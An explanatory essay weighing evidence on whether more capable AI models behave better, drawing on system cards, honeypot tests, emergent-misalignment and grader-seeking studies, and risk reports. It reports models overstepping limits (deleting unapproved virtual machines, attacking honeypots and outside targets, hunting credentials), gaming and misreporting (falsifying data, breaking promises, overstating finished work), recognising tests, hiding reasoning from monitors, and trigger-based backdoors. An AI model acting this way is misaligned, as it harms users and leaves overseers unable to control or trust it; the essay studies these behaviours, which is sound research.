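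Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and the difference was greater for small models. Extended reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9% for one with 100 billion, according to Takemoto's fitted formula.

A model can share most people's preferences without being moral. On average, the people in the experiment preferred to save the fit over the overweight and those of high social status over those of low status. A model that ignored status would score as further from human preferences, though many of us would think it had the better view. Most participants also came from Western countries, and Takemoto says that the distance doesn't measure agreement with any universal moral standard.

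The dilemmas also test moral competence rather than moral motivation, since a model only has to choose whom the car should spare. The results are evidence against the no-correlation claim only to the extent that a model's answers reflect what it would try to bring about, and they don't bear on the possibility claim.

Ahmad and Takemoto also found that newer versions of a model were not always closer to human preferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further away than Claude 3 Haiku. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with a score of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. If the update left the model at least as capable as before, its capability can't have determined which group it preferred to save.

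### Why the developers may explain the pattern

More capable models may behave better only because their developers also tend to spend more on alignment, meaning the work of getting a model to behave as they intend. This extra work could even hide a harmful effect of capability. Suppose that

conduct = *b* × capability + *c* × alignment effort

and that developers put in *d* more units of alignment effort for each extra unit of capability. Someone who compares models by capability alone will see conduct improve by *b* + *c* × *d* per unit. If *b* is −1, *c* is 3 and *d* is 1, the result is +2. Capability makes conduct worse in this example, yet the more capable models behave better.

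Takemoto tried to deal with this problem by allowing for differences between model families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Models in one family come from the same developer and probably go through similar training. Within families, larger models still tended to be closer to people, which makes it less likely that developers' wealth explains the whole trend. Takemoto also adjusted for release date, in case training methods had improved over time, which made almost no difference. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend over time to appear.

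Takemoto mostly chose models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, because models without this training often give unreliable answers. We therefore can't infer from the results how size would affect moral judgement without it. Takemoto accepts that only controlled experiments could fully separate the effect of size from the effects of other factors that vary with it, but considers such experiments impractical for models as large as today's.

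OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows why it is difficult to separate the effects of capability and training on a model's conduct. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and used the time to tighten security and strengthen its alignment training. Astra was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had also worked harder on Astra's behaviour.

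### Misbehaviour in OpenAI's models

Developers publish system cards, reports on how a new model did in tests. OpenAI's 2026 cards include estimates of how often its models misbehave when its own staff use them for programming. To make these estimates, OpenAI takes real tasks that employees gave its coding agent, keeps each conversation up to a certain point, and has different models continue from there. Another AI simulates the tools these models use, so nothing real gets damaged.

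An AI monitor then rates any misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse than the less capable GPT-5.5 in one setting and better in another. OpenAI's system card for Sol reports more level 3 actions than for GPT-5.5. In one case from real internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it cleared out three others without asking and may have destroyed someone's unsaved work. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, however, Sol misrepresented whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

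Conduct improved with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on the same 54,218 tasks, 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's were flagged by the monitor at level 3 or above. The rate fell by 53%, from 0.135% of tasks to 0.063%. None of these flags was at level 4. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

These figures give only modest support to the likelihood claim. Severe misbehaviour was rare, and OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that anything not forbidden is allowed. But even rare problems become numerous when many people use a model. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 severe flags.

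Another pair of OpenAI's models comes closer to separating capability from alignment training. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, is about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is from the newer generation and behaved much better. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking puzzles and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. The table shows how often each model attacked this "honeypot" and its results on Sandbox Bench, a hacking test with 22 targets.

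| Model | Sandbox Bench targets beaten | Attacked the honeypot | Attacked it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 22 | 59.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1 of 22 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1 of 22 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 22 | 0% | 0% |

The two Sols had similar hacking ability but behaved very differently, so capability can't explain the difference. The newer generation's training probably explains it. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during that training, though it says it did not build training exercises to imitate this test. The comparison supports the idea that training can change a model's conduct while leaving its abilities much the same. It supports the possibility claim less strongly, because a model may avoid a honeypot for reasons other than its final goals.

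Comparing models within one generation is a rough way to hold alignment training steady while capability varies. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the honeypot less often than Sol did (19.7% of the time) and succeeded in about half of its attempts, compared with about nine in ten for Sol. Sol's greater capability may have made its conduct worse, or Luna may have been just as willing to cheat but less likely to spot the opportunity.

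In a simulated workplace test, unintended harm showed no clear trend with capability among models of the same generation. The models handled emails, purchases and other office tasks with confusing instructions. Without a policy on when to ask for permission, Luna caused unintended harm in 19.7% of cases, the mid-range Terra in 13.5%, and Sol in 18.8%. Astra, from the next generation, did so in 3.4%. The differences within the older generation are much smaller than the improvement between generations, as we would expect if alignment training mattered more than capability here.

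### Capable models are harder to test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This is reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

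In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, about half of Astra's responses at the highest reasoning setting included reasoning about being tested. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

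The UK's AI Security Institute got a less favorable result when it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by contributing malicious code to other people's software. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might not have done the same in the real world. The Institute warns against relying on this, because other models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

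Astra is also better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which developers use to monitor it. In one comparison of reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection this way when told to do so. A capable model may therefore have a better record partly because it is harder to catch. This makes any correlation between capability and good conduct less reliable, and good test results a weaker reason to dismiss the likelihood claim.

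### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can also change a model's conduct directly by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none.

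The broad misalignment seems to have depended on the original examples showing an assistant secretly harming its users, not on the insecure code alone. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. An apprentice whose boss teaches him to hide faulty wiring might similarly come to think of himself as a crook and start stealing from customers too.

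In another version of the experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The resulting model was broadly misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. Its conduct changed while its capability stayed the same, because a single set of weights produced both kinds of behaviour.

The experiments support the possibility claim for models at about GPT-4o's level, so far as hostile answers reflect goals at all. They also bear on the no-extra-difficulty claim, which would be weaker if making a model malign also damaged its abilities. Only 67% of responses from an open model fine-tuned on the insecure code were coherent. But Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got 99% coherence by fine-tuning models on other harmful material, such as bad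 medical advice, so misalignment doesn't have to make a model incoherent. Coherence is only a basic measure of ability, though, and these models were nowhere near superintelligent.

The bad traits also appeared together, even though nobody trained GPT-4o to want humans enslaved. This counts against the idea that developers can vary a model's dispositions one at a time. Someone who wanted a model that secretly wrote insecure code but was otherwise kind would have to work against this tendency. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about whether goals can vary independently of intelligence, not whether they can vary independently of one another. Even if every cruel model were also dishonest, a model could still have both traits at any level of intelligence.

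The linking of traits gives reasons both for and against the likelihood claim. A small mistake in training could spoil a model's behaviour in areas the developers never thought about. But good traits might spread in the same way, and repairs may take little training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour.

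In experiments cited by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, models trained to cheat on their tasks also became more misaligned in unrelated situations. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to cheat against its developers' wishes.

### Whether more training makes a model follow its grader

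Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes a model aim more at satisfying its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is usually impossible to tell from behaviour alone, because if the grader rewards honest answers and the developers want them too, a model that aims to satisfy the grader will behave just like one that aims to satisfy the developers.

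Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, and fine-tuned two copies of each model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. They used fine-tuning because a capable model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised that it was being tested.

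Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
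|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Odds make the change easier to compare. The odds of breaking the promise are the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it. For the early version, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task instead of honesty roughly doubled these odds:

(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 2.1

For the late version, it multiplied them by about 68:

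(0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. So more training could appear to make the model better or worse, depending on what it thought the grader rewarded. Developers who saw only the good result might conclude that the model had come to value honesty.

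Højmark and colleagues also tested models on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices among those other authorities changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

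This is better evidence than a comparison of released models, because none of these versions had safety training that could hide the effect. But capability and the amount of reinforcement learning rose together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered. The type of training clearly makes a difference. When the researchers tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the version trained to cheat and 2 for the ordinary one. The researchers did not find the effect in Olmo 3, which is another reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces it.

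The o3 results count against the no-correlation claim, at least within this training run, because later versions tended more strongly to follow the grader. The results also give some support to the likelihood claim for models without safety training. They don't show the models' final goals because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model might seek high scores for their own sake or to protect some other aim.

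### A cancelled release and a low risk rating

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

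As OpenAI's models became more capable, their conduct in agentic work got worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, better with GPT-6 Astra and worse again with GPT-6.1 Astra. These three changes at one company show that a more capable model isn't always better behaved, but they are too few to estimate a correlation. The cancelled model also gives some support to the likelihood claim, because OpenAI was trying to make its models safe and still produced one that it considered unsafe to release, although its tests caught the problem in time.

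The decision also shows how selective release can distort the evidence. Suppose developers train 100 highly capable models and 100 weaker ones, and half of each group behave well. They release all the weaker models, but only the highly capable models that pass a safety test. If 90% of the well-behaved capable models and 20% of the badly behaved ones pass, the public gets 45 well-behaved capable models and 10 badly behaved ones. About 82% of the released capable models would then behave well, compared with 50% of the weaker ones, although capability and conduct were unrelated before the test.

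A low risk rating can also be misleading. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to low. METR reviewed that rating in October 2026 and agreed with it as a best guess. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

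Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe if it got the opportunity, and a 1% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model has the same motives but a 50% chance of success, the risk rises to 5%. The first model's risk is low largely because it would be unlikely to succeed, so the low figure is no evidence that its motives are good.

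METR's review is weak evidence for or against the likelihood claim, because METR didn't conclude that the models have bad goals. But it weakens the argument that capable models must be benign because none has yet caused a catastrophe.

### How to isolate the effect of capability

To find out what capability does to conduct, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data and then divide each size into three groups. One group would get ordinary alignment training. Another would get none. The third would get training towards an unwanted trait, preferably a harmless one, such as steering users to a particular brand of tea even when they ask for the best. The researchers could then fit the equation

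conduct = *a* + *b* × *C* + *c* × *A* + *d* × *C* × *A*

where *C* is capability, and *A* is 1 for alignment training, 0 for no such training and −1 for training towards the unwanted trait. The effect of an extra unit of capability is *b* + *d* × *A*, so it can differ between the groups. Different theories predict different patterns:

| What capability does | With alignment training | With neither | With training towards the unwanted trait |
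|---|---|---|---|
| Improves conduct by itself | Better | Better | Better |
| Strengthens whatever training teaches | Better | No change | Worse |
| Makes conduct worse by itself | Worse | Worse | Worse |

If intelligence leads to good goals, we should expect the pattern in the first row, where the most capable models tend to give honest advice about tea whatever their trainers wanted. If capability mainly helps a model learn what its trainers teach, larger models should become better at promoting the tea, perhaps by suggesting it only to people likely to believe them.

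The researchers would have to decide whether "the same training" means showing every model the same examples or training every model to the same score. Larger models will probably learn more from the same examples, and smaller ones will probably need more training to reach the same score. Ideally, the researchers would run the experiment both ways to see whether the answer changes.

The tests would also need to give every model chances to cheat that even the smallest could recognise and take. Otherwise a weak model might seem honest only because it missed them, as may have happened with GPT-5.6 Luna. Since larger models are better at recognising tests, researchers could combine ordinary tests with changes to the models' beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did.

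Such an experiment would directly test whether capability changes conduct when alignment training stays the same. It would also help people forecast how future systems will behave, though the results might not hold for systems much more capable than those tested. If training towards the unwanted trait worked as well in the largest models as in the smallest, that would further support the possibility claim. If it failed more often in more capable models despite determined efforts, critics of the thesis would have experimental evidence that some combinations of intelligence and goals are harder to produce than its defenders expect.
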